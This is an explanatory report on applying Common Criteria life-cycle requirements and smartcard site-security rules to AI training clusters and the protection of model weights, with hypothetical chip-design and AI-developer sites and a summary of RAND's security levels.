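# Common Criteria life-cycle requirements applied to AI training environments and model weights

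## What Common Criteria asks about how a product is developed

Common Criteria (CC) is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the American NSA and Germany's BSI, contributed to the current edition, CC:2022, which has five parts. A companion volume, the evaluation methodology (CEM), breaks each requirement into work units, which are the checks an evaluator carries out.

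Much of the standard covers the product's functions, design and resistance to attack, while the life-cycle support class (ALC) covers the people and sites involved in developing it. Under ALC, an evaluator asks where the developer builds the product, who can change it, which version the customer received and how it was delivered, and what the developer does when someone reports a security flaw.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face similar questions about their own work, especially about the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. ALC offers them detailed requirements and an established method for checking compliance. Applying it to AI training is a proposal, not established practice. The standard's examples come from chips and conventional software, so any statement about how a requirement would apply to a training run is an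 inference from its wording.

### How an evaluation works

The developer begins by choosing a target of evaluation (TOE), which the laboratory will examine. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) allows a TOE to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. The developer then writes a security target (ST), which lists the assets to protect, the threats to them, and the assumptions about the environment where the TOE will run. For a payment-card chip, the assets would include its cryptographic keys, and one threat would be an attacker who probes the circuit to read them.

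Two kinds of requirement follow from that description. Functional requirements state what the TOE does to counter the threats. Assurance requirements, which include the ALC requirements, state what evidence the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. The ST also assigns some protective measures to the operational environment, which is everything outside the TOE's boundary. The evaluator does not evaluate those measures and assumes that the customer will put them in place.

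A laboratory evaluates the ST first, to establish that the planned measures would counter the threats if they worked, and then evaluates the TOE against it. For ALC, this second stage reaches well beyond paperwork. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) suggests that evaluators try to bypass the access controls on the developer's version-control system, sample its change records and interview staff. It also treats visits to development sites as the expected way of confirming that people follow the written procedures, and any decision to skip a visit to the development environment needs consultation with the authority overseeing the evaluation. (In Europe a laboratory can also audit a site separately from any one product.)

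The certifying body comes last, and the CC covers it only briefly. Part 1 places the certification process outside the standard's scope. That process can include an independent inspection of the laboratory's results and end in a public certificate. The certificate means only that the TOE met every assurance requirement in its ST, which gives the stated level of assurance that the TOE meets the functional requirements in the same ST. It does not show that the TOE is fit for a particular use or free of flaws that someone may discover later, as happened with ROCA, a weakness in certified chips.

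Certification authorities and others keep catalogues of evaluated products, which would list any certificate for a frontier model or an AI laboratory's site. Whether one exists cannot be determined from the standard itself. The examples of TOEs in Part 1 of Common Criteria range from a cryptographic co-processor to a complete local area network and include no machine-learning model, but they are only examples. Catalogue entries need careful reading because they often name the commercial product when the evaluation covered only part of it. A certificate for a security chip or an operating system inside an AI data centre would not extend to the model produced there.

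### The nine families of life-cycle requirements

The CC divides each class into families, each covering one topic, and divides each family into numbered components. A developer claims one component from a family, and higher-numbered components are usually stricter. ALC has nine families.

| Family | Components | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_CMC, configuration management capabilities | 1 to 5 | Label the TOE uniquely and, at higher components, identify every item that goes into it and control, record and automate changes. |
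| ALC_CMS, configuration management scope | 1 to 5 | List everything under that control, from the TOE alone up to the tools that built it. |
| ALC_DEL, delivery | 1 | Write down and use procedures that keep the TOE secure on its way to the customer. |
| ALC_DVS, development security | 1 to 2 | Protect the design and implementation at every development site and, for DVS.2, justify that the protection is sufficient. |
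| ALC_FLR, flaw remediation | 1 to 3 | Track reported security flaws, find corrections and get them to users. |
| ALC_LCD, life-cycle definition | 1 to 2 | Document how the organisation develops and maintains the TOE and, for LCD.2, measure it. |
| ALC_TAT, tools and techniques | 1 to 3 | Use well-defined development tools and, from TAT.2, follow implementation standards. |
| ALC_TDA, development artifacts | 1 to 3 | Record exactly which source elements went into the TOE at the time of its generation and, for TDA.3, regenerate the TOE. |
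| ALC_COMP, composition | 1 | Integrate a component built on top of another one correctly, and check that the delivery and acceptance procedures fit together. |

The families and numbers match the contents list of Part 3 in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), but the names vary a little between volumes, so the codes are the safer reference. ALC_DVS is "Developer environment security" in Part 3 and "Development security" in the methodology, and the title of LCD.1 refers to life-cycle "processes" in Part 3 and a life-cycle "model" in Part 5. The codes may also change, since a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2022) lists a draft 2026 edition of Part 3, and Common Criteria (2025) collects errata and interpretations for the 2022 texts, which anyone preparing a real evaluation would need to consult.

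The CC divides configuration management into two families. The capabilities family (CMC) covers how well the developer controls configuration items, and the scope family (CMS) covers which items the developer must control. Each CMS level adds to the one before. CMS.1 covers the TOE and the evaluation evidence, CMS.2 adds the parts of the TOE, CMS.3 the implementation representation (source code, for a software product), CMS.4 the reports of security flaws and their status, and CMS.5 the development tools, with their versions and settings. At CMC.5, the highest capabilities level, the evaluator also checks that the developer's production procedures would produce a TOE like the one under test. For small software this can mean compiling and linking it again. For a smart card it can mean watching the production line and comparing a fresh copy with the test samples.

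The development security requirements (ALC_DVS) call only for the measures that are "necessary" for the particular product, whereas the configuration management requirements are the same for every product. The measures can be physical (locks and guards), procedural (cancelling access rights when someone leaves the team), personnel-related (background checks on new staff) or logical (protections on development machines). DVS.1 requires the developer to describe the measures and apply them. DVS.2 also requires a written argument that the measures are sufficient against the attacker named elsewhere in the ST, including an analysis of how the measures support one another across all sites.

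The vulnerability analysis family, AVA_VAN, defines that attacker. Its components correspond to rising attack potential, the CC's rating of the effort an attack takes. A developer who claims that the finished product resists stronger attackers must therefore also defend the development sites against them. The developer must protect the product in transit to the same standard, and Common Criteria's methodology requires the evaluator to confirm that delivery is not the weak point in an otherwise secure process.

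### Which requirements come with which assurance level

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) groups components into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Most developers claim a level instead of choosing components individually, and they must meet every component in the level they claim. The numbers in the table below are component numbers, and a dash means that the level has no requirement from that family. AVA_VAN is not part of ALC, but the table includes it because the ALC_DVS.2 justification depends on it. The table omits ALC_FLR, ALC_TDA and ALC_COMP because no level includes them.

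| Level | ALC_CMC | ALC_CMS | ALC_DEL | ALC_DVS | ALC_LCD | ALC_TAT | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| EAL2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| EAL3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| EAL4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| EAL5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| EAL6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| EAL7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Common Criteria requires site security only from EAL3 up, so a plain EAL2 certificate does not cover the security of the site where the developer built the product. The written justification in DVS.2 is required only from EAL6 up, where the product must also resist attackers with high attack potential.

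Surprisingly, no EAL requires the developer to have procedures for correcting flaws and telling users about them, although from EAL4 upwards the developer must keep flaw reports under configuration management. A developer can choose to add the flaw remediation requirements, ALC_FLR, through what the CC calls augmentation. Part 5 notes that ALC_FLR and ALC_TDA are both common additions.

A developer may augment an EAL by adding a component from a family outside the level, or by replacing a component with a stricter one from the same family, and must justify the addition. The CC does not recognise claims that remove a component from a level, such as "EAL4 minus delivery". A developer also cannot augment an EAL in an ST that claims exact conformance to a protection profile, which is a ready-made statement of requirements for a type of product.

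For AI, the individual ALC components are a more useful guide than the EAL number, because the upper levels require much besides life-cycle controls. EAL6 requires a formal model of the TOE's security policies and a semi-formal design description, and it is hard to see what either would look like for a neural network whose behaviour nobody designed line by line. Part 5 describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical to retrofit to an existing product line. An AI developer who wanted strict site security could claim EAL4, replace DVS.1 with DVS.2 and add ALC_FLR, and so avoid the formal modelling.

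### The AI objects

A training cluster is the set of linked accelerators (chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic), storage, networks and software on which a developer trains a model. It may fill one or more buildings, and the developer may own or rent it. The nearest CC concept is the development site, which is any place where people design, build, store or test the TOE before delivery. The concept seems to fit well because the methodology counts production as part of development, and a cluster produces weights much as a factory produces chips. The security documentation would have to name every location and the work done there.

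Training can take months, and hardware fails during that time, so the training software periodically saves the model's state as a checkpoint. A checkpoint contains the weights at that moment and usually whatever else the software needs to resume the run, such as the optimiser's running statistics and the position in the training data. A checkpoint is a natural candidate for a configuration item because a change to it carries forward into everything trained from it, including the final model.

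The data pipeline, which collects, filters and mixes the training data, has no exact counterpart in the CC. The filtering code is ordinary software, but the data is neither source code nor a tool, and outsiders wrote much of it. The closest requirement is in the capabilities family, where the configuration management plan must specify who accepts components from other manufacturers into the product and by what criteria.

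Weights are the product of this process, or at least the most valuable part of that product. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Weights could serve as a TOE, since Part 1 accepts a downloadable binary file as a form of software TOE. But weights compute nothing on their own. A more plausible TOE would also include the software that runs the model and the filters and access controls around it, because those are the components whose security functions an ST could describe in the CC's standard language.

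A partner is a separate organisation that receives the weights, such as a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. In the Common Criteria methodology, the ALC_DVS family covers moving an unfinished TOE between development sites, and the ALC_DEL family covers delivering the finished TOE to the consumer. The handover could fall under ALC_DVS if the partner fine-tunes or tests an unreleased model, because the partner then resembles a second development site, or under ALC_DEL if the partner only runs a finished model, as a customer would.

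### Two aims of protection

ALC is difficult to apply to AI mainly because it protects development so that the finished product will be secure in use. The methodology gives two reasons for guarding a development site. Someone who interferes with the work may plant a vulnerability, and someone who learns the design may find it easier to exploit an existing one. Both reasons concern attacks on the product once a customer has it. The stated objective of ALC_DVS therefore requires only as much confidentiality as is necessary to ensure that "secure operation of the TOE is not compromised".

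An AI developer shares that aim but also needs to keep the weights from being copied, because theft does harm even if every legitimate copy still works perfectly. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and no later patch will reach the stolen copy. A chip maker's stolen design files are a step towards an attack but still take considerable work to exploit, whereas stolen weights are a working product once the thief has the hardware and software to run them.

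One ALC_DVS work unit means something quite different under each of the two aims. In it, the evaluator examines the developer's confidentiality policy, which should list the development information that must stay secret and the staff who may see it. For example, a developer might train a model for 90 days, offer the day-90 model to customers over the internet, and keep the day-40 checkpoint in storage.

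If the aim is a secure product, the evaluator considers how a thief could use the day-40 checkpoint to attack the released model. The thief might search the checkpoint for inputs that make it misbehave and then try them on the released model, where some would probably work. That risk justifies some protection. If the developer had abandoned the run and released nothing from it, there would be no product to attack, and so no reason under ALC_DVS to keep the checkpoint secret. If the aim is to keep the weights from thieves, the checkpoint matters in its own right, because it may be nearly as capable as the released model and the thief could train it further. Even if the run is abandoned, the checkpoint belongs on the same list as the final weights, with the same few authorised readers, until the developer has destroyed every copy.

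The methodology's wording favours the first reading. An evaluator who judges the developer's measures insufficient should justify that judgement by pointing to a potential exploitable vulnerability, and "someone could copy this file" is not obviously a vulnerability in the TOE. However, the evaluator decides which measures are necessary by looking first at the ST, which may set a security objective for the development environment itself. The methodology's example is a rule that only staff with security clearance may develop the TOE. An AI developer could write a comparable objective for the secrecy of all weights and checkpoints, released or not. The methodology does not rule this out, but a certifying body might not accept an objective that protects the developer's own asset rather than the security of the customer's product.

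Such an objective would still leave a gap after development ends. ALC covers the TOE up to delivery, and after that evaluators assume that the operational environment is sound. This is reasonable for a chip, because the customer takes it away. But customers of many frontier models never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to servers run by the developer or a partner. On an ordinary reading, those servers are the operational environment, so the evaluation would not cover the copies of the weights in daily use. The developer could include the serving systems in the TOE, which Part 1 permits, since a TOE can be a whole network with its servers. Keeping the weights secret in service would then become a functional requirement for the laboratory to test, but the evaluation would be much larger and more expensive.

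## A chip-design site audited against the minimum site requirements

The Common Criteria methodology requires evaluators to check that a development site is secure enough, but it sets no minimum, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same site. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (MSSR, 2023) makes this less likely by setting a common minimum. Certification bodies from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom issue such documents jointly, and smartcard vendors and evaluation laboratories contributed to the work. Version 3.1 of the MSSR also covers larger devices with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

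### What ALC_DVS.1 and ALC_DVS.2 require

ALC_DVS.1 requires the developer to write development security documentation that describes the measures at each site and the protection of anything that travels between sites. Besides the confidentiality policy, the documentation must include an integrity policy that identifies the material nobody may alter without permission and the staff who may alter it. The evaluator judges from the documentation whether the measures are sufficient and looks for evidence that people on the site apply them.

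ALC_DVS.2 also requires the developer to justify in writing why its security measures are sufficient. Under ALC_DVS.1, a developer could write that the design server is in a locked room and leave the evaluator to decide whether the lock is good enough. For ALC_DVS.2, the developer has to explain how long the door would hold, how soon guards would arrive, and what would stop a bribed engineer from copying the files.

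The MSSR is written for products that must resist attackers with high attack potential (AVA_VAN.5), although evaluators can use it from EAL3 upwards. A developer can adapt it to the site and then cite it to support the ALC_DVS.2 justification. Meeting it may not be enough, because the evaluator must also check whether the ST requires anything stricter.

### Objectives, policies and measures

The MSSR consists of controls, each on one subject, such as visitors or back-ups. Every control has an objective (what the site must achieve), policies (the written rules it needs to achieve this) and security measures (what evaluators expect to find). Some controls also give examples, which sites don't have to copy.

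| Control | Objective | Policy | A measure | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site perimeter | Have at least two lines of defence, one that detects intruders and one that stops them | Explain how the two lines work together | Show that the stopping line holds for longer than guards take to arrive | A fence with sensors around a concrete building |
| Monitoring | Detect unauthorised processing | Set out what the site logs and how it assesses the logs | Keep administrators' logs out of their own reach and check them at least monthly | Payment schemes require three months of logs online and a year offline |
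| Back-up | Keep product information intact, available and, where required, confidential | Protect back-ups as well as the originals | Test the back-up arrangements regularly | Small sites make daily, weekly and monthly copies |

A developer may change, replace or omit a measure only with a justification that gives clear evidence of the required level of security. The developer cannot omit an objective as long as its control applies to the site. A measure is one known way of reaching the objective, and another way may work as well, but without the objective there would be no standard for judging the replacement.

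Developers can meet the perimeter control in different ways. Examples of a stopping line include concrete walls, barred windows and partition walls reinforced with a steel grid. Where staff handle no physical chips and only view electronic data, the MSSR allows a logical barrier instead, such as a development network with strong login credentials and no product data stored on local machines. A developer can also leave out a control that does not apply, such as a chip shredder in an office that never holds chips, but must justify the exclusion.

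"Shall" marks a rule that permits no deviation, while "should" marks a preferred option that a developer must explain not choosing. The Joint Interpretation Library applies this distinction inconsistently. Many of the measures use "shall" even though the document allows a developer to replace any measure with a justification. A cautious developer would ask the certification body before replacing a "shall" measure.

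The MSSR takes its structure from ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security. A developer may submit its ISO 27001 documents as evidence, but an ISO 27001 certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to pass a Common Criteria evaluation. The certificate covers an organisation's system for managing its own risks, and the organisation has considerable choice over what the system includes and which risks to accept. The MSSR requires the site to protect a particular kind of product against a stated attacker. A company whose certificate covers only its head office could have an unprotected chip laboratory, and a company without a certificate could still protect its laboratory well.

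### The site's assets and their owners

Suppose a company designs payment-card chips at a site with 60 engineers, a server room and a small laboratory for testing sample chips. The site sends finished designs to a mask shop, which makes the templates for printing the circuits onto silicon. The company claims EAL4 augmented with ALC_DVS.2 and AVA_VAN.5. This example applies the actual MSSR rules to the hypothetical site.

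The audit begins with an inventory of assets. The most important is the TOE, which starts as a layout file and becomes a mask, then a pattern on a wafer (a disc of silicon that holds many chips), then single chips and finally cards. The inventory would also cover source code, design tools, cryptographic keys, penetration-test results and the alarm system. A typical inventory gives each asset's format, location, back-ups and criticality, and states whether the asset needs confidentiality, integrity or authenticity. Rejected chips and scrap count as assets at every stage.

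The MSSR requires every asset to have an owner, meaning a person or entity with management responsibility for it, whether or not they hold legal title. For instance, the head of the layout team might own the layout database. She could ask the IT department to run the access controls, but she would remain responsible for protecting and classifying the database and for regularly reviewing who can open it.

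### From public to very critical

The classification scheme has five levels, and the rules are stricter at higher levels. The examples in the table are guesses at what this site might hold.

| Class | Who has the information | Possible example | Access from outside the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A data sheet on the company's website | No limit |
| Restricted | Company staff, and outside organisations under a confidentiality agreement | A guide for card makers | Allowed under company rules |
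| Sensitive | Members of specified teams | Source code for test software | The MSSR contradicts itself |
| Critical | A few individuals with a strict need to know | Details of the chip's defences against probing | Forbidden |
| Very critical | Very few people, working with specialised tools | The complete layout database | Forbidden |

Version 3.1 contradicts itself on remote work. One paragraph bars remote access to development networks that process sensitive information, while several others permit it from a locked-down company machine in a place the company has approved. All of them forbid remote access for critical information and above.

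The Joint Interpretation Library reserves the top level for hardware designs. A modern chip design fills huge databases and needs purpose-built tools, so extracting anything useful would take a thief long enough that someone would probably notice, even if an insider helped.

These classes also affect the evaluation of the finished chip. A laboratory rates the difficulty of an attack partly by how much the attacker must know about the product, so an attack that needs critical design details counts as harder than one that needs only a public data sheet. Under the MSSR, developers classify information on the same scale. If critical details leak from the site, the chip becomes easier to attack than its certificate implies, even though nobody has altered it.

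For critical and very critical material, the MSSR recommends a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must be present for all access and every action. The rule uses "should", so a developer could propose an alternative, but would have to show that it protects the material equally well. At this site, an engineer exporting the layout database would need a second authorised person with her throughout, and an approval by email the day before would not meet the rule as written.

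### Scrap and imported parts

The laboratory breaks some of its sample chips during testing. A competitor or an attacker can still learn how the circuit works from a broken chip. Where confidentiality matters, the site must therefore destroy rejected and surplus material until the remains are useless. The destruction process should also allow the site to trace every piece. If the laboratory received 500 samples and has 460 left, its records should account for the other 40.

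In the disposal examples, a rolling mill shreds the chips, cutting each edge of every chip three times, and a camera records the process. Hard disk pieces may be no larger than 10 square millimetres, and solid-state drive pieces no larger than 1 square millimetre. Company employees should witness the disposal of sensitive items.

To protect the product, the site should have procedures for checking that each part from outside is authentic and unaltered. If the part comes from another secure development site, the two sites must protect it during the transfer. If it comes from an untrusted source and a change to it could compromise the product, the transfer should include an inspection. The MSSR applies this especially to code that goes into the chip's permanent memory, because a backdoor there would end up in every card.

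The site must encrypt and sign the layout files it sends electronically to the mask shop, because the design has to stay both secret and unaltered. A signature alone is enough for files that only have to stay unaltered.

### People, rooms and networks

The company should run background checks on candidates, in proportion to the information they will handle and within local law. Typical checks cover references and criminal records. The rules also apply to contractors and students, and someone who transfers from another department must meet the same requirements as a new recruit. Confidentiality clauses must remain in force after the contract ends. When someone leaves, the company must withdraw their access promptly, or immediately if it dismissed them for misconduct.

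The building is divided into zones, and its high security areas include anywhere people can reach critical or very critical material, as well as the rooms that control the alarms and door locks. These areas should require two forms of identification, such as a badge and a PIN, and typically have an automated mantrap (a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed) at the entrance. Staff must escort visitors throughout the development area. Cleaners and suppliers must be supervised in security areas unless they have joined the team and accepted the same rules as everyone else.

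No single employee should be able to grant access unnoticed. An engineer who wants to enter the laboratory must apply in writing or electronically, and the people responsible for the area must approve the request. One employee should set the access rights while another issues the badges.

The site should separate its development network from the rest of the company's network, either physically or with virtual networks behind firewalls, and should allow no wireless connections to it. Nobody should be able to view or change configuration items from outside the development area, even from elsewhere on the corporate network. Systems with content rated sensitive or above must have their own isolated computing environment, so they cannot run on an ordinary shared server. The Joint Interpretation Library also forbids any arrangement that lets one person open a data channel into or out of a security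 zone alone.

Inside the network, people should see only what their work requires. Engineers should not have administrator rights on the systems they use, and management must review everyone's access regularly, for example every six months.

### Incidents

In the MSSR, an event is a possible breach or a failed safeguard, and an incident is one or more events with a significant chance of harming the business and its security. For example, if the laboratory door rejects a badge at 2 a.m., the access system must log the attempt, and security staff should find out what happened. If an engineer forgot that her night access had expired, the matter ends there. If the badge belonged to someone who no longer works there, the site has a possible incident and evidence that it failed to cancel access on time.

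The developer should detect attempted and successful breaches promptly, check whether its response worked, and keep records of all significant incidents. Lessons from these incidents should go into the yearly staff training. *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a separate chapter on reporting weaknesses and managing incidents.

### The evaluator's visit

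The evaluator turns the MSSR into a checklist before the visit. On site, she has to determine whether the measures work correctly and support one another, and whether each justification for a missing or altered measure is sound. To do this, she could follow a single asset. She might pick the layout database from the inventory, ask its owner why it is very critical, compare the list of authorised users with current staff records, and ask to see who entered the server room in a particular week.

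The most direct published account of using the MSSR is the presentation *Experience with the JIL document*, from a trial phase that began in July 2013 and made the requirements mandatory for smartcard evaluations for two years. According to the presentation, the examples helped evaluators understand the extent of each requirement and helped developers see what was expected. Audit checklists became easier to write. A company could also use the MSSR to inspect its subcontractors' sites before an evaluator did.

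The document's main drawback was its length, about 60 pages, which could raise costs if a developer had to add measures or an evaluator had more to check and report. But according to the presentation, clearer requirements should reduce the risk of a failed audit and even out costs between laboratories. These are early impressions, since the first projects had only recently started and none had finished. They concern clarity and cost, and give no evidence on whether audited sites suffered fewer thefts or break-ins.

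### Announced visits

A sceptic could object that an audit samples a site's procedures on days that the site knows about in advance. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024) even comes with a checklist that it recommends developers complete before the audit. Managers can make sure that every screen is locked and every visitor has an escort for two days, even if staff neglect these rules for the rest of the year.

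The MSSR's rules on records let evaluators check how a site operated before their visit. The site must log all attempts to enter, along with the activities of users and administrators, and it should keep records of staff training and significant incidents. It should also audit itself at planned intervals, with auditors who do not review their own work. An evaluator who visits in October can therefore ask who entered the laboratory on a particular day in February, and good behaviour during the visit will not make up for a missing record. Forging months of consistent records across several systems would also be much harder than tidying up for an inspection.

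This reply is convincing for anything a machine records automatically, but weaker for what people do unrecorded. A log can show that two authorised people entered the server room, but not that the second one watched the first. An employee who slips through a door behind a colleague leaves no badge record, although a camera may catch it. The records also belong to the site, so the rule that keeps administrators away from their own logs is very important. An audit can give good evidence that a site has followed its procedures for months, but much less evidence that those procedures would stop a careful insider.

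### Certifying a site without a product

A large chip maker may use a dozen sites around the world, and one mask shop may serve many chip makers. If every product evaluation included a visit to every site, different laboratories would inspect the same mask shop repeatedly. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007) describes a way to avoid this repetition. Germany's BSI led the work and tested the procedure with several evaluation laboratories before publication. The document is guidance and does not bind national schemes.

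Under this approach, a laboratory assesses a site independently of any product. The site's operator writes a site security target, the equivalent of a product's ST. It describes the site and the life-cycle phases carried out there, such as design or testing, and lists the threats, along with the ALC components the operator claims the site meets. If the evaluation succeeds, the site receives its own certificate, which later product evaluations can reuse.

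Splicing then joins the sites for a particular product. This is necessary because sites that are each secure may still not work together securely. Staff at the design centre might assume that the mask shop checks the signature on the layout file, while staff at the mask shop assume that the design centre has already checked everything. Each site could then pass its own audit even though nobody had verified the file. The product evaluator therefore studies the complete life cycle, using the requirements of the life-cycle definition family (ALC_LCD), and confirms that the developer has chosen the right sites and that their work connects properly.

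The evaluator also compares attack potentials, because each site must claim protection against attackers at least as strong as those the product has to resist. A mask shop certified only against moderate attackers could not simply be reused for a chip that claims AVA_VAN.5.

A site's earlier assessment can be reused even if it does not cover everything a new product needs. Suppose the design centre has a certificate, but its test site was assessed only for the configuration management requirements of EAL3 and the chip needs EAL4. The company can have the test site assessed for the missing requirements and receive an updated certificate, which other products can then use. It can also have the extra work done within the chip's own evaluation, but then the test site cannot reuse that work later.

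Reusing the certificate saves money, but if an evaluator misses a weakness at the mask shop, every product that relies on the certificate inherits the error. The splicing check might not find the error, because it focuses on how the sites fit together and takes most of the findings at each site as given.

### Site audits in the EU scheme

The European Commission adopted the EUCC, the EU's voluntary Common Criteria scheme, in January 2024. It builds on the framework that 17 member states already used. The EUCC regulation does not define site certification as such, and TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* describes developers' worries that the old arrangements would end. TrustCB, a certification body, replies that site certification was never an official part of the previous European scheme either. It says that the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities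 have accepted one another's site audit reports for more than a decade under a working-level agreement, and that this agreement will continue under the EUCC. TrustCB sells site certification, so it has an interest in this answer, and an informal agreement gives developers less security than a rule in the regulation would.

The EUCC does provide a standard form for the audit results. ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025) introduces the site technical audit report, or STAR, which contains the information another laboratory or certification body needs to reuse the findings for a similar product. TrustCB offers these reports for chip factories, design centres and data centres if the site is involved in developing or producing chips, operating systems or application software intended for a security evaluation.

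It is less clear how long a site result remains valid. The 2007 guidance allows reuse only within the certificate's "period of validity" and on the assumption that the site has not changed. TrustCB promises certification "at a manageable interval", but its public description does not give a number of years. A developer would have to look up the period in the certification body's procedure and plan its product evaluations around it.

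In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added the STAR methodology to the EUCC's official documents and replaced the older site requirements with version 2 of the EU's MSSR. Both now apply to smartcards and to hardware with a protective casing. Previously, ENISA's 2023 edition was binding for smartcards, while version 3.1 from the Joint Interpretation Library had only "trial use" status for both types of product. As of September 2026, ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* still lists version 2 of the MSSR and version 1 of the STAR methodology as current. A developer who wants an EU certificate should therefore check the detailed rules against version 2, which may differ from version 3.1.

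The new documents apply to certifications that begin after the change, while those already under way may continue with the earlier versions. The same regulation also clarifies that a change to a certified site is major, and should lead to a re-evaluation, if it could weaken the assurance behind the certificate. The European Commission's example is a change to the site's confidentiality or integrity controls that could affect secure development or production. Other changes may be minor, although some still require a partial evaluation. Moving the hypothetical company's layout database to a server shared with other firms would almost certainly be a major change, while replacing a broken camera with a similar model would probably be a minor one.

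## A training cluster treated as a development site

A chip-design company can usually show an evaluator the building where it does its most sensitive work. An AI developer may spread its own sensitive work over leased data centres, offices, cloud machines and employees' homes, and other companies control some of those places.

Suppose a developer with 900 employees is training a new model. It leases two halls in a data centre for the training cluster and rents more machines from a cloud company to prepare data and test checkpoints. Most researchers work at the head office, some at a smaller office abroad, and 40 from home. Outside firms label data, test the model for dangerous behaviour and repair servers. The TOE is the finished model and the software that runs it, and the ST claims ALC_DVS.2.

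### Which places belong on the list

The table applies the CC definition of a development site to the hypothetical developer, and every entry is an inference.

| Place | Work done there | Would ALC_DVS reach it? | Who could let an evaluator in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased data-centre halls | Training, and storage of weights and checkpoints | Yes | The landlord for the building, the developer for its halls and machines |
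| Head office | Writing training code and controlling runs | Yes | The developer |
| Office abroad | Studying checkpoints | Yes | The developer, within local law |
| Cloud tenancy | Preparing data and testing checkpoints | Yes, including the building | The developer for its own account, the cloud company for everything beneath it |
| Employees' homes | Reviewing code and watching runs | Yes, if staff can see or change protected material there | The employee |
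| Data-labelling firm | Writing and rating example answers | Uncertain | The firm, if its contract requires it |
| Outside testing firm | Testing the unreleased model | Probably | The firm, if its contract requires it |
| Server repair company | Repairing failed parts | Yes, if parts leave the halls with data on them | The repair company |

The leased halls matter most, and the developer controls only part of what the evaluator needs to see there. The landlord employs the guards and runs the cameras and outer doors. The developer can describe these measures in its security documentation, but it cannot make the guards answer questions or hand over past entry records. If other tenants use the building, the landlord may also refuse to show records that name their staff. The developer would therefore need to write the evaluator's right of access into the lease before signing it.

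This problem is worse for the cloud tenancy. The developer can show an evaluator its own settings and access lists, but the cloud company's administrators run the software that separates one customer from another. A large cloud company is unlikely to admit a different laboratory for every customer. It could instead have the data centre certified once as a site, much as a mask shop can, and let each customer's evaluator reuse the result. In the splicing check, the evaluator would then have to establish, for example, who erases a drive when the developer stops renting it.

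An ordinary cloud tenancy might fail anyway, because the MSSR requires an isolated computing environment for content rated sensitive or above, and a developer would struggle to justify a lower rating for its checkpoints. The developer would therefore need machines that no other customer shares.

Visiting 40 homes is impractical, and some employees would refuse. The simplest answer is to keep homes off the list by ensuring that nobody can reach protected material from them. An engineer who can change a run's settings from home can alter the TOE, so the integrity policy covers her laptop even if she cannot download the weights. If she can only view a chart of the run's progress, an evaluator might reasonably leave her home out.

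The testing firm's status also depends on what it receives. If the developer keeps the model in its own data halls and the firm sends prompts over a secure link, the firm holds only test results. These still need protection because they may describe how to make the model misbehave. If the developer sends the weights, the firm stores and tests the TOE at its office, which then needs the same protection as the data halls.

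### RAND's five security levels

ALC_DVS does not specify what measures a training cluster needs against a foreign intelligence service. The most influential attempt to specify them, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand.

Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but protection against them starts only at SL3, so a developer could truthfully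 claim SL2 and still be unable to stop an employee from leaving with the weights.

RAND based the levels on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Each level adds to the measures recommended for the one below. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off employees' own devices. SL3 lets authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 isolates the storage and adds confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it.

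RAND's levels address the theft and copying of weights, which ALC_DVS handles poorly. They do not cover tampering, and so leave out the integrity of the product, which ALC_DVS protects well. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Nevo's separate proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national programme to reach the top level and included sabotage and malicious modification among the threats.

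RAND considered five environments where a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. Training and research fall within ALC_DVS. Public access normally belongs to the operational environment. Internal use is harder to classify. When a developer's staff use an unreleased model every day, the developer has not yet delivered the TOE, so an evaluator could reasonably treat the machines that run it as part of a development site.

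### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed published counterpart to the MSSR for AI. The Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

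The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls in ten families. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 and kept that number after an update on June 4. The draft is deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff programmes that take years to prepare, and leaves most ordinary security controls to existing standards.

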